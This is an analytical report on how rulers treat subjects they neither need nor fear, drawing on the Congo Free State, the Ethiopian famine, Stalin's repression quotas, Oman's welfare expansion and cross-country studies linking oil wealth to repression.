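# Neglect and cruelty toward people a ruler neither needs nor fears

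## Useful subjects, threatening subjects and subjects who are neither

Rulers have nearly always depended on the people they rule. Subjects grow the food, pay the taxes and fill the army, and a ruler who lets too many of them die or flee ends up poorer and weaker. Rulers have also had reason to fear their subjects, since people who can fight for a ruler can also fight against him. Need and fear explain much of what governments do, including running schools and secret police. It is much less clear how a ruler treats people whose work, money and support he can do without, and who could not hurt him if they tried.

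Few historical cases show clearly how rulers treat people they neither need nor fear. Rulers tend to fear the people they need, because a workforce large enough to make a ruler rich is usually large enough to strike or revolt. Many rulers have also imagined plots among people who had no means of plotting, so a ruler may massacre powerless people out of fear. People of no use to a ruler often live on land he wants, which gives him a separate motive to harm them. A ruler with no use for one group has also always needed another to guard, feed or deport it, and guards and clerks have views of their own. A ruler who could hand farming, policing and soldiering to obedient artificial intelligence might need nobody at all, but no such ruler has existed, so the evidence has to come from partial cases.

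### Four combinations

In this report, subjects are *useful* if the ruler needs their labour, taxes, military service or support. Subjects are *threatening* if he believes they are able, and perhaps willing, to remove or harm him, even if he is wrong. A group can be either, both or neither.

Black South Africans under white rule were both useful and threatening. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in *Foundations of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition*, points out that white settlers shut indigenous people out of the land but still depended on their labour, first as tenant farmers and farm labourers, later as mineworkers. That dependence gave the workers some power. People keep a good deal of control over how hard they work, so whoever lives off their labour has to pay for overseers, surveillance and punishments, and workers can raise that cost. If Wright is right, usefulness itself makes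 people a mild threat, which is one reason the two are hard to separate.

The Congo Free State is close to a case of subjects who were useful but not threatening. Leopold II, king of the Belgians, held the territory as a personal possession from 1885 to 1908 and never set foot in it. He wanted ivory and then, above all, wild rubber, and he needed people to tap it in the forest. His officials and the companies he licensed set quotas for villages. Armed men held women hostage until their husbands brought in the rubber, and burned villages that fell short. Soldiers cut the hands off corpses to prove to their officers that they had not wasted cartridges, and sometimes they cut hands off living people. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the dead vary widely, but many historians put the loss in the millions, much of it from disease and hunger. Villagers and some of the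 king's own soldiers rebelled, but no revolt came close to ending his rule, which he exercised from Belgium. It ended when a campaign abroad pushed the Belgian state to take over the colony.

A ruler's need for people does not alone protect them from cruelty. In the Congo, that need motivated the cruelty, because Leopold's agents used terror to make people work for next to nothing. Need protects people when they would be hard to replace and the ruler expects to want them later. Leopold's agents wanted that season's rubber, and after ruining one village they could turn to another.

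The Ethiopian famine of 1983–85 shows how a government treated people who were threatening and not useful. David Marcus (2003) notes in *Famine Crimes in International Law* that the famine struck hardest in the parts of the country that harboured separatist movements. The foreign minister told an American diplomat that "food is a major element in our strategy against the secessionists". "Not useful" is only roughly right here, since peasants in those regions could have paid taxes in a peaceful year. The government seems to have cared less about that revenue than about the rebels the peasants might feed.

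Refugees on a modern battlefield come about as close as anyone in wartime to being neither useful nor threatening to an army. In *Micro and Macro Sociological Causes of Violent Atrocities* (2013), Randall Collins describes the order in which an army hands out food and water: its own troops first, enemy prisoners next, and refugees "a distant third". Prisoners come before refugees because an army can question or trade them, while it can get nothing from refugees, who may go thirsty even if nobody hates them.

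### Five things a ruler can do with people he neither needs nor fears

A ruler can care for subjects he neither needs nor fears, providing for them although he gets nothing back. He can leave them alone, so that they keep the land, resources and freedom they need to provide for themselves. He can abandon them, withdrawing or withholding what they depend on while he still controls what they would need to replace it. He can remove them, by expulsion or killing, because they occupy or consume something he wants. Or he can torment them because he wants them to suffer.

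Leaving people alone and abandoning them are both forms of neglect, in which the ruler fails to provide out of indifference and does not wish anyone to suffer. Cruelty is the deliberate infliction of suffering, and torment is only one kind. Leopold's agents were cruel in order to get rubber, and other rulers have been cruel to deter or to punish. Most of these purposes disappear when a ruler neither needs nor fears people, though he may still terrorise them into leaving land he wants. A ruler who goes to real trouble to hurt such people, and wants nothing they have, probably wants their suffering for its own sake, which is roughly what psychologists mean by sadism.

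Leaving people alone and abandoning them can look alike from outside. Suppose a fire destroys the only hospital in a remote region, a day's drive from the next one. If the ruler rebuilds it, he cares for the region. If he does nothing, but the residents have the money to hire doctors or the freedom to invite a foreign charity, he leaves them alone. Now suppose he does nothing and also keeps in force a ban on private clinics, a permit system for travel to the capital, and his own claim on all the income from the region's mine. Even if he wasn't thinking about hospitals when he made these rules, they stop the residents from replacing what they lost, so he has abandoned them. His attitude may be the same as if he had left them alone, but far more people will die because he controls the alternatives.

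Intention separates neglect from removal and torment. A ruler who wants the region for a pipeline might be glad of the fire, or might start it, because people without a hospital move away. A ruler bent on torment would want the sick to stay, and might close the roads. Torment, like exploitation, requires that the victims go on existing, whereas removal and neglect do not. A rough test of a ruler's intention is how he would react if everybody in the region emigrated overnight, in good health. A neglectful ruler would hardly notice, a ruler set on removal would be pleased, and a tormentor would miss having people to hurt. Leopold would also have lost something, because he needed their labor.

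A ruler can neglect people whether or not he foresees the harm. He may not know that the hospital has gone, because his officials keep no records or dare not tell him. Or he may read a report estimating that four hundred people a year will die without it, and ignore it. The second ruler is more culpable, but this is still neglect, because foreseeing a death is different from wanting it. Foresight is still evidence of intention, though. If he knows about the problem, could fix it for a trivial sum, and refuses year after year, one starts to wonder whether he wants the deaths.

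These definitions don't handle well a region too poor to run a clinic even without the ruler's interference. If he made it poor by taking the mine, this is abandonment. If it was always poor, the case falls somewhere between leaving alone and abandonment, because he has taken nothing and blocked nothing, yet the residents lack what they need to provide for themselves.

### Older distinctions: Wright, Marcus and Collins

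Social scientists and lawyers have drawn similar distinctions. Wright asks whether the oppressor needs the oppressed. He defines exploitation by three conditions: the exploiters' material welfare depends causally on the deprivation of the exploited, this happens because the exploited have no access to certain productive resources, and the exclusion benefits the exploiters because it lets them appropriate other people's labour effort. He uses the term "nonexploitative economic oppression" for cases where the exclusion benefits one group at the expense of another but nobody appropriates any labour. Oppressors of that kind do not need the people they exclude and would lose nothing if those people disappeared.

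Wright compares South Africa with North America. European settlers grew rich by taking land in both places, but he argues that in North America, unlike in South Africa, they did not rely on Native labour, so they could pursue genocide when Native Americans resisted. He recalls the nineteenth-century American saying that the only good Indian was a dead one, and remarks that nobody has coined the same saying about workers, because employers want workers who are obedient or conscientious.

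The contrast between the Congolese, whose labor was needed, and Native Americans, whose labor was not, oversimplifies the history, since European fur traders depended on Native trappers for generations. Native Americans also held land that settlers wanted, and they fought to keep it. Their fate is therefore evidence about unneeded people who are in the way and resist, but little evidence about unneeded people who do neither. The Congo also shows that needing people may do little to restrain an exploiter. He has a reason not to exterminate his workforce as a policy, but he can still kill a great many of them.

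Wright's condition about exclusion is useful on its own, even where there is no labour to appropriate. People a ruler does not need can often get by if he leaves them their land and their freedom to trade. They are much worse off once he has denied them access to resources, and this exclusion is the difference between abandoning people and leaving them alone.

People who seem unneeded can still be useful. João Alexandre Peschanski's *Exploitation and Oppression in Erik Olin Wright's Social Theory* discusses Marx's industrial reserve army, the unemployed people whose availability holds down the wages of those in work. An employer profits from them even though they look superfluous to him. This objection to calling people unneeded applies wherever a ruler still wants human labour, but not where he wants none, because the unemployed cannot hold down wages when nobody is hired.

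Marcus, a lawyer, sorted governments' conduct in famines into four degrees according to the ruler's state of mind. He coined the word "faminogenic" for conduct that creates or aids a famine. In the first degree, a government deliberately uses hunger to destroy a population it finds troublesome. In the second, it recklessly continues its own policies after learning that they are causing mass starvation. In the third, an authoritarian government that arguably has the means to respond is indifferent and ignores the famine. In the fourth, the government is incompetent or hopelessly corrupt, and people starve although it may not want them to.

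Marcus would criminalize only intent and recklessness, because officials who are merely indifferent or inept often lack the guilty mind that criminal law requires. If drought ruins the harvest and a ruler sits on full granaries without a thought for the hungry, Marcus calls his conduct deplorable but not criminal. But his definitions cover anyone who knowingly or recklessly *prolongs* starvation as well as anyone who starts it, so a government that also turned back relief trucks could be guilty of a crime. Once again, it matters whether the government blocks the alternatives. *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025) calls Marcus's scheme the most ambitious attempt to formulate famine as an international crime, and reports that scholars of comparative politics took it up more than lawyers did.

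Marcus's degrees of famine crime do not cover neglect that kills people a few at a time. He follows the economist Amartya Sen in reserving "famine" for starvation virulent enough to cause widespread death, and he gives India as the example of a country with a vast malnourished population and no famine since 1943. Deaths in a region that loses its hospital are more like those from India's chronic hunger than those from a famine.

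Collins asks a different question, about how close people are to the suffering they cause. *Three faces of cruelty* (Collins, 1974) distinguished ferocious from callous cruelty. It also described an ascetic kind, which he associated with people who deny themselves everything and deny it to others too. He thought that ferocity had once been part of the dominant order's ceremonies but no longer was, while the danger of callousness was growing because modern technology makes destruction more efficient and hides the results. His 2013 essay restates the contrast as one between ritualistic cruelty and bureaucratic callousness. Ritual cruelty is public and prolonged, and close-knit groups practise it on people outside their moral boundary. Bureaucratic callousness comes from long chains of command, in which those who write the rules never see their effects. Collins's examples include economic sanctions,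 which fall mainly on the poorest people in the target country.

Collins gives two reasons to doubt that a ruler who neither needs nor fears his subjects will remain merely callous toward them. The first is that people may be attacked because they are weak. In the New York draft riots of 1863, crowds that kept losing to the police turned on isolated black residents, whom they beat, burned and hanged. The rioters did associate these victims with the war they hated, but Collins thinks the crowds chose them largely because they were easy to dominate. The second reason is that callousness can lead to ferocity. People without food, water or washing become dirty and diseased, and the guards and onlookers who meet them feel disgust more readily than pity. Collins sees this in the Armenian deportations, where people along the route maltreated marchers who were already dying of hunger and exposure.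 He relies on a handful of vivid episodes, so we cannot infer how often neglect turns into cruelty. But it is unsafe to assume that a ruler's neglect will remain only neglect, since the people who carry it out may develop a taste for cruelty.

### Rentier states

These kinds of cases are all few in number and lack good statistics. There are more cases and better data for rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil or gas rather than on taxing their people. In economics, "rent" in this sense means income from owning something, typically a natural resource, as opposed to wages or profit.

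The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, gave the usual definition of a rentier state. Rent, which exists in every economy, predominates; it comes from abroad; only a few people help generate it, while the rest distribute or spend it; and the government is its main recipient. The requirement that the rent come from abroad, for which Beblawi cites Mahdavi's work of 1970, is important because rent collected at home depends on tenants who produce something, so a ruler living on it would still need a productive population. Selling oil to foreign buyers removes that need. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, by Beblawi's figures, no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force produced and distributed the oil wealth, which supplied over 90 per cent of government revenue.

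Little has changed in the most dependent countries. According to Ziad Daoud's *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, oil still provides about 90 per cent of Iraq's state income, and taxes in the Gulf monarchies come to less than 5 per cent of GDP, against about 25 per cent in advanced economies. Daoud extends the idea to foreign aid, canal tolls, land sales and sovereign wealth fund returns, all of which a government can receive without much work by its people.

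Rentier states are the nearest thing to a large sample of rulers who can do without their subjects' work and taxes. There are dozens of these states, some with half a century or more of records. Researchers can compare them with their neighbours and with themselves before they had oil income, though they dispute what the comparisons show. The rulers of these states are still a poor match for a ruler who needs nobody, because they need people to staff the army and the police, and a crowd in the capital can bring down a government whatever its income.

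Some oil states spend generously on their citizens, but they still want something from them, if only loyalty. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began sharing out the oil money, partly by having the state buy land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to the market. Beblawi says the sheikh wanted to give those families a stake in the new state. Iraq's government employs about 40 per cent of the country's workers at roughly twice private-sector pay, which Daoud regards as a blunt way of distributing oil income. Such spending is a poor guide to how these governments would treat people whose loyalty was worth nothing to them. Kuwait's plan to raise fuel prices, which Daoud also describes, gives a small hint. The increase would apply to foreign residents, whose labour the country uses but whose political support it does not need, and not to citizens.

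## How fear of subjects produces both terror and welfare

A ruler who thinks his subjects might overthrow him can frighten them, pay them or share power with them. Most rulers do some of each. The same fear may lead one ruler to build both a secret police force and free hospitals. The mix depends a good deal on how much money he has and how well he can tell who is against him.

### Repression, payment and concession

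Suppose a ruler values staying in power at $10 billion and sees a 20 per cent chance of losing it. He should be willing to spend up to $1 billion on anything that halves that chance, and for this calculation it doesn't matter whether the money goes to police or hospitals. If he saw only a 1 per cent chance, he would spend at most $100 million, even to eliminate the danger. I doubt any ruler does this arithmetic, but models of dictatorship mostly assume that rulers act roughly as if they did.

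Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019), in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?*, distinguish people's ability to rebel from their willingness. Repression works mainly on ability. An opposition with its leaders in prison can't organise much, and bystanders learn that joining is dangerous. The ruler has to pay for police, soldiers and informers, and he also takes on risks. Soldiers may refuse to shoot, or change sides, and an army strong enough to put down a revolt is also strong enough to depose him. A massacre may make people who had only grumbled before willing to fight.

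Payment makes people less willing to rebel, since those with a subsidised house and a government salary have something to lose. It also uses money the ruler and his associates could have kept, and it can make people more able to rebel, because a movement can use their savings and schooling. Cammett and colleagues think this matters most in oil states with less money to distribute, such as Iraq and Algeria, where a modest rise in private incomes does more to finance an uprising than to discourage one. In the richest Gulf states, citizens already have too much to lose. The model behind this argument illustrates it but does not test it, since its makers chose assumptions that would give the result. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, likewise conclude that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can trigger it.

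Concession means giving opponents some real power, for example through an elected parliament. It costs little money, but the ruler may lose control of policy and eventually his office. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites sometimes grant the vote because it is hard to take back, whereas protesters know that a ruler can cancel a subsidy once they have gone home. Rulers who would lose an election rarely choose this option. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, give the example of Russia's Constituent Assembly. The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the votes in the election of November 1917, held just after they seized power. Lenin let the assembly meet for a single day and then locked the delegates out.

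Concession is also slow because new institutions take long negotiations, as Ishak (2019) points out in *Autocratic Survival Strategies*, so a ruler facing an uprising this month has to rely on money and force. Her study of 88 authoritarian countries between 1981 and 2006 suggests that rulers often met violent uprisings with more spending and more repression, but met strikes and demonstrations with repression only. A one-point rise in her index of mass violence was associated with about 2 per cent more public spending a year later, and with 0.23 points more repression on a scale from 0 to 8 that covers torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. However, her spending figures include the running costs of the army and the police, so some of the extra spending may have funded repression.

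### Why repression reaches harmless people

All this assumes that the ruler knows whom to repress, and usually he doesn't. People who would join a revolt have good reason to hide it, so he can't assume that those who applaud him are loyal. Terror makes people hide their views more carefully, so he knows even less.

Gregory and colleagues model a dictator who believes he will fall if the share of enemies in the population passes some limit, so he removes people to keep it below that limit. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 100 of them enemies, and the ruler believes the limit is 5 per cent. With perfect information, he would have to remove 53 people, all enemies. If only three in ten of the people his police pick up are enemies, he has to remove 200 people, 140 of them harmless. If the police did no better than chance, the share of enemies would never fall, however many people they took. In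 *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), the same three economists conclude that a rational dictator with poor information will kill and imprison people knowing that many of them are not his enemies.

They tested the idea on Stalin, whose police worked from quotas. In July 1937 he gave regional party secretaries five days to report how many people they proposed to shoot or deport. The secret police chief in Western Siberia suggested 10,924 people for execution and 15,036 for lesser punishment, and Moscow allotted him 5,000 and 12,000. Officials set many of these numbers before identifying the people. In 1930–32 and 1937–38, extrajudicial tribunals sent 715,272 people to their deaths and 928,892 to the camps, about 1.5 per cent of the adult population.

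The figures fit the model, but they also fit other explanations. A paranoid ruler would kill harmless people too, and policemen judged on meeting quotas will fill them with whoever they can find. We can't tell from the archives what share of enemies Stalin thought he could tolerate. Under any of these explanations, harmless people died because the state believed that somebody among them was dangerous.

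The same ignorance can also produce welfare. A ruler who can't tell who is hostile can't target his payments either, so he may subsidise bread or build clinics for everybody, including people who would never have opposed him. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, theorises that dictators give benefits to everyone because they can't identify the radicals, and that when surveillance lets them do so, they arrest the radicals and cut back the benefits.

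### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) reports that childhood deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the rate fell from 263 to 109 over the same years and was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

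The comparison is rough. Eibl and Hertog label the Omani figures child mortality, which normally means deaths before age five, and the others infant mortality, which means deaths before age one. If the labels are right, the true gap is wider, because child deaths include infant deaths. The difference in income is a bigger problem, because Equatorial Guinea had very little oil until the mid-1990s, so for much of the period only Oman had substantial oil income. Still, after some fifteen years of large oil revenues, about one child in nine was dying in Equatorial Guinea.

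Oil revenue began to make Oman rich in the 1960s, but Sultan Said bin Taimur still spent little on his subjects' welfare. He hated debt and stalled the few health and education projects he had started. His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education.

By then the sultan faced a rebellion. A leftist and nationalist movement had taken up arms in 1965 in Dhofar, in southern Oman. Its supporters' main grievance was that they remained poor and hungry while oil money came in and neighbouring countries prospered. In 1968 the movement became openly Marxist and set out to liberate all of Oman and the other Gulf sheikhdoms, which turned a regional revolt into a fight for control of the state. A second organisation appeared in 1969 and recruited discontented young people across the rest of the country. The British consul general doubted that the sultan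 could last beyond 1971.

Sultan Said concluded from this that schools bred rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". In the summer of 1970 the newer organisation attacked the armed forces in northern Oman, and in July Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing.

Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. Between 1970 and 1973, the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Government spending more than doubled by 1971 and rose another 70 per cent in 1972. Qaboos did this without cutting the army, and in 1975, when the budget had passed 500 million rials, he still gave 45 per cent of it to defence and security. He also welcomed rebels who changed sides, and British diplomats reported that the beginnings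 of civilian government in Dhofar were splitting the rebel movement. His forces had defeated it by 1976. Because he used soldiers and public services at the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed to the victory.

Teodoro Obiang, the president of Equatorial Guinea, took power in a coup, and the main threat to his rule has been another coup. A ruler can guard against coups by enriching a small circle and the security forces, so Obiang had less reason to build clinics.

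### What happened in other threatened states

Beblawi and other writers on rentier states expected oil rulers to hand out money to keep people quiet. Economists who build formal models of dictatorship expected the reverse, because a ruler living on oil revenue gains little from a healthy, educated workforce and may find one dangerous. Eibl and Hertog think the economists are right except when an organised mass movement tries to take over the central government, which makes the ruler generous.

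Other kinds of threat should not have this effect. A ruler can buy off a few rebellious princes one by one. Separatists want to leave the country, so better national hospitals won't satisfy them. Governments tend to fight them with soldiers or punish them by withdrawing services, much as Ethiopia's government did with food in the 1980s. Oil matters because a ruler with plenty of oil money can pay for both soldiers and schools, while one who is short of money has to choose.

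To test this beyond Oman, Eibl and Hertog used the V-Dem database, which includes a 0-to-4 score for how active movements hostile to the political system are. They counted a country as threatened from the first year it scored at least 3, meaning "a substantial threat to the regime", and distinguished movements targeting the central government from separatist ones. They called a country oil-rich if it consistently had at least $500 of oil income per person and had begun production before 2000. Their data start in 1950.

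They then estimated how each threatened country would have developed without the threat. They identified the trends that unthreatened countries shared, measured how closely the threatened country had followed those trends before the threat, and projected its development on that basis. The estimated effect is the gap between the country's actual development and the projection over the next 15 years. The table gives the average effects, with a star marking those that differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level.

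| Outcome | Oil-rich, movement after the centre | Oil-rich, separatists | Oil-poor, movement after the centre | Oil-poor, separatists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access to health care (0–4 scale) | +0.25* | +0.06 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| Equal access to basic education (0–4 scale) | +0.22* | +0.36* | −0.09 | −0.12* |
| Primary enrolment (percentage points) | +9.7* | −8.9* | −5.9* | +11.5* |
| Secondary enrolment (percentage points) | +15.0* | +0.4 | −0.5 | −5.5* |

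Only oil-rich countries facing a movement that sought control of the central government improved on every measure. An extra fifteen teenagers in every hundred attended school, which is a large effect. The gains in equality were smaller. For health equality, the gain was about a sixteenth of the scale.

The other columns fit the theory less neatly. Access to education became more equal in oil states that faced separatists, and by more than in the states where the theory predicts an improvement. But each separatist estimate is based on only three to seven countries, so I wouldn't read much into those columns either way. The main result is based on 14 to 16 threatened oil states for the equality scores, nine for secondary enrolment and seven for primary.

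Eibl and Hertog also ran a more conventional regression, which lets the effect of a threat vary with oil income. At Oman's oil income of $8,000 a head, their equation implies that a movement seeking control of the central government raises health equality by about 0.8 points and secondary enrolment by about 8 percentage points. The two methods don't estimate quite the same thing, but their results differ enough that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. They found no clear effect on primary enrolment in the regression.

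Some of their further checks narrow the finding. It holds for left-wing movements but not clearly for religious or right-wing ones, perhaps because leftists are the ones who demand redistribution. It does not appear when they replace oil income with income from other minerals or foreign aid, though those sums are much smaller. Physical repression rose after every type of threat in both oil-rich and oil-poor countries, so the oil rulers who built schools under threat generally increased repression too.

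### The spending packages of 2011

When uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the Gulf monarchies again responded by spending money. Ishak describes them raising state salaries, creating government jobs, dropping planned subsidy cuts and handing out cash. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion of new spending in February and March, including tens of thousands of new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600 at the time) and free basic foods for more than a year, officially to mark national anniversaries.

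Kuwait's gift did not go to foreigners, who made up about two thirds of the residents. The state could deport any who made trouble.

Oman used all three methods within a few months. After protests in the port of Sohar, Sultan Qaboos promised 50,000 jobs, his security forces used lethal force against demonstrators, and he gave the country's advisory council some legislative powers. In Bahrain, the king offered each family 1,000 Bahraini dinars just before protests began. The protests went ahead anyway, and he crushed them with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces.

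Most of these monarchies survived with little unrest, but some of them might have done so without spending the money. Rulers with oil wealth also don't always use it to placate their opponents. Muammar Gaddafi had a great deal of oil money in Libya but went to war with his. Across her larger sample, Ishak found that oil wealth was associated with extra spending at low and moderate levels of threat, but that the difference faded as threats became severe.

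### Whether Qaboos was simply more benevolent

Qaboos may just have been a kinder man than Obiang or his own father, Sultan Said. In 1966 he complained privately that his father was cut off from the people and ignored their demands. Said faced the same rebels and had much the same oil, but did almost nothing for his subjects, so fear alone can't explain what a ruler does.

Eibl and Hertog find some evidence of Qaboos's motives in the British archives. He told officials that Oman's stability depended on developing it quickly, and he asked for projects himself. The diplomats had been scathing about his father and had no obvious reason to flatter Qaboos in confidential reports. But they saw development as a remedy for revolution, and may have read their own view into what he said. A ruler who wanted schools out of kindness could also easily have justified them to the diplomats on security grounds.

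The other Arabian oil monarchies provide stronger evidence. Eibl and Hertog found that rulers there also expanded welfare rapidly after waves of subversion, including some who had no colonial advisers and had not taken power in a palace coup. Sheikh Rashid of Dubai approvingly quoted King Faisal of Saudi Arabia's saying that "revolution comes from poverty". Benevolence is unlikely to explain why half a dozen ruling families all expanded welfare in the same two decades, just as Arab nationalists were overthrowing neighbouring rulers.

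The statistics control for permanent differences between countries but include no measure of a ruler's character. A kind ruler could therefore bias the results only if he tended to come to power at about the time the threat arose. This happened in Oman, and in Abu Dhabi too, where Sheikh Zayed replaced his miserly brother in 1966. In both cases fear of revolt helped bring about the change of ruler. The threat would then still be a cause of the welfare, but partly because it led a frightened family and its foreign patrons to pick a more generous man. The study can't show how much of the effect came about this way, or what Qaboos would have done in a country with no rebels.

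### If the fear went away

If fear drives both terror and welfare, a ruler who stopped fearing his subjects would lose one reason for each. He might still do either, because he needed healthy workers, cared about his people, or enjoyed hurting them. How much his subjects gained or lost would also depend on what fear had made him do. Russian peasants would have been far safer if Stalin had thought them harmless, but Omani children might have waited much longer for a school if their ruler had not feared his subjects.

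Eibl and Hertog didn't directly test even the weaker claim. They coded a country as permanently threatened once a serious movement had appeared, so they measured what happens when a ruler begins to fear his subjects but not what happens when that fear ends. They also didn't test whether rulers with oil who faced no threat provided less welfare than rulers without oil.

Oman's government went on providing generous services after the leftist movements had all but vanished by the late 1970s. Eibl and Hertog explain that welfare programmes are hard to reverse, partly because taking them away gives the opposition something to rally around. A ruler who keeps the clinics open for that reason still fears his subjects, so Oman is consistent with the inference. The protests of 2011 showed that Qaboos had some reason to be afraid. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in the essay series The Intelligence Curse,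 doubt that welfare won by threats is stable, because a regime that has bought people off can always go back to repression.

The closest thing to a test of what happens as rulers become less afraid comes from China, where counties acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. According to *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, surveillance led local governments to spend more on security, arrest more political activists and provide fewer public goods. So terror and welfare need not decline together. These officials still had opponents to fear, but once they could better identify them, they had less reason to please everyone else. This evidence suggests that a ruler who is gradually becoming safer may cut welfare first and keep arresting people as long as he can find anyone who seems dangerous.

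Surveillance may not make a ruler safer. Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, argues that it can frighten citizens into silence but can also help them coordinate, which stimulates the dissent it was meant to prevent. A ruler who watches everyone will also find more people to fear if he is inclined to look for them. Even if he were secure, he would keep arresting people unless he believed it.

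## Whether rulers who need no taxes treat people worse: cross-country studies

A ruler who lives on taxes loses money when his subjects die, fall ill or go to prison. If a worker pays him $500 a year, imprisoning her for ten years costs him $5,000 in tax, plus the cost of the cell. Vaccinating her child for a few dollars may bring him another taxpayer. If his income comes instead from an oil field that foreign engineers run, neither choice affects it, so he has one fewer reason to keep people healthy and educated and to avoid hurting them.

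This theory predicts that rulers of rentier states provide less for people and use more violence against them. Either prediction could be true without the other, and researchers have mostly tested them separately, by comparing countries that have a lot of oil with countries that have little. They agree more about violence than about provision.

### Oil and repression

DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, tested the prediction about violence on 141 countries between 1977 and 1999. They assume that a leader needs money to stay in power and can get it either from citizens or from natural resources such as oil. Repression removes threats to him but also costs him tax revenue. People whom the police kill or imprison stop paying taxes. Others who see it happen trust the state less and become less willing to pay, which matters because no government can audit everyone.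 Both losses grow with the number of victims. They matter little to a leader with oil income, so DeMeritt and Young expect him to repress more than a leader without it.

Their main measure of repression was an index from 0 to 8 that covers the same four abuses as Ishak's, from torture to political imprisonment. They repeated the analysis with two versions of the Political Terror Scale, one based on Amnesty International's reports and the other on the US State Department's. They measured oil both by whether fuel brought in more than a third of a country's export revenue and by fuel rents per head, which is the value of the country's oil and gas production, minus extraction costs, divided by its population.

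Six ordered logit models estimate how each factor shifts the odds that a country falls into a higher category of repression. Each model pairs one of three measures of repression with one of two measures of oil. All of them control for democracy, income per head, population, war, violent dissent, mountainous terrain, the leader's insecurity and the country's repression in the previous year. More oil went with more repression in all six models.

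The table shows how much oil changed the probability of each score on the main index, in percentage points, for an otherwise typical country.

| Repression score | Fuel exporter compared with non-exporter | Highest fuel rents per head compared with lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least) | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| 1 | −4.5 | −11.0 |
| 2 | −5.8 | −20.6 |
| 3 | no clear change | no clear change |
| 4 | +6.2 | no clear change |
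| 5 | +2.8 | +17.2 |
| 6 | +1.0 | +11.9 |
| 7 | +0.4 | +8.0 |
| 8 (most) | +0.1 | +3.7 |

A fuel exporter was about ten percentage points more likely to score 4 or above, but hardly more likely to be among the most violent states. The effects in the right-hand column are much larger because the comparison is extreme. The world's highest fuel rents per head have belonged to small Gulf monarchies, and few countries could ever move that far. However, the models hold the previous year's repression fixed, so they measure only what oil adds within a year. If repression this year makes repression next year more likely, the effect of decades of oil income would be larger.

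The result for fuel exporters is more reliable than the result for rents per head. It held for all three measures of repression when DeMeritt and Young allowed for the Middle East and North Africa being both oil-rich and repressive, while the result for rents per head remained statistically significant for only one. Fuel exporters also had more killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Higher rents per head were associated with more killing and torture but had no clear effect on the other two.

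### Whether these rulers attack people they don't need

These findings are weak evidence against the idea that rulers simply ignore people they don't need. Torture isn't neglect, and DeMeritt and Young describe the abuse as "indiscriminate", but their indices measure how common each abuse is and give little information about who suffers it. A government that tortured a thousand rebels could get the same score as one that tortured a thousand passers-by.

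In their theory, oil money makes repression cheaper for a ruler but gives him no new motive to hurt people. Suppose he thinks that arresting the men of a restless village would make him safer, and he values that safety at $1 million, but the arrests would lose him $3 million in taxes. He leaves the men alone. If oil money replaces most of his tax revenue and the loss falls to $200,000, he arrests them. But if the village had never worried him, he would have no reason to make the arrests, even if they cost him nothing.

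On this reading, the additional victims in oil states are mainly people the ruler fears but no longer needs. DeMeritt and Young also use the ruler's fear of revolt to explain why the effect is concentrated in the middle of the scale. Oil money replaces the lost taxes, but it doesn't protect him from the revolt a savage crackdown might provoke, so he may stop short of one.

Oil could still endanger harmless people by making the police careless. In Gregory and colleagues' model, a dictator with poor information rounds up many harmless people along with his enemies. He has a reason to identify and release the harmless ones if they pay taxes, but he loses no revenue by leaving them in prison if they don't. Repression would then become more indiscriminate, although it would still begin with the ruler's fear of his enemies and not with a wish to hurt the harmless.

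### Regime types, protests and oil discoveries

Nahapetyan (2021), in *Determinants of state repression*, also found that resource wealth is associated with more repression. Wider political rights did not reduce the harm unless a country was a liberal democracy. Among autocracies, the harm was most common under military rule and under personalist rule, where one man dominates both the army and any party. Regimes run by a dominant party tended to avoid it. This may be because a ruling party needs members and organisers across the country, so its leaders depend on many people even when they don't need their taxes.

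Nahapetyan also found that resource wealth leads to more protest, which may provoke the government to use force. If so, some of the violence in oil states comes from rulers having more to fear, perhaps because there is more money to fight over.

*Oil discoveries, civil war, and preventive state repression* gives stronger evidence that fear drives repression. When a country finds oil, potential rebels have reason to fight now, before the state becomes richer and harder to defeat. The government can see this and has reason to strike first. The study found that states expecting more oil wealth increased repression in the years after a discovery. Independence from taxes can't explain that increase, because a government still waiting for its oil money needs its taxpayers as much as before.

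Need and fear are therefore hard to separate in these data. DeMeritt and Young control for riots, guerrilla attacks and assassinations, but a ruler can fear a revolt that hasn't started. A cleaner test would compare rulers with and without oil who all felt safe, though there may be too few of them.

### How autocrats respond to the threat of revolution

In *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010) argue that a leader can prevent a revolution either by providing more public goods, such as roads and schools, or by suppressing the "coordination goods" that rebels need to organise, such as a free press, freedom of assembly and easy communication.

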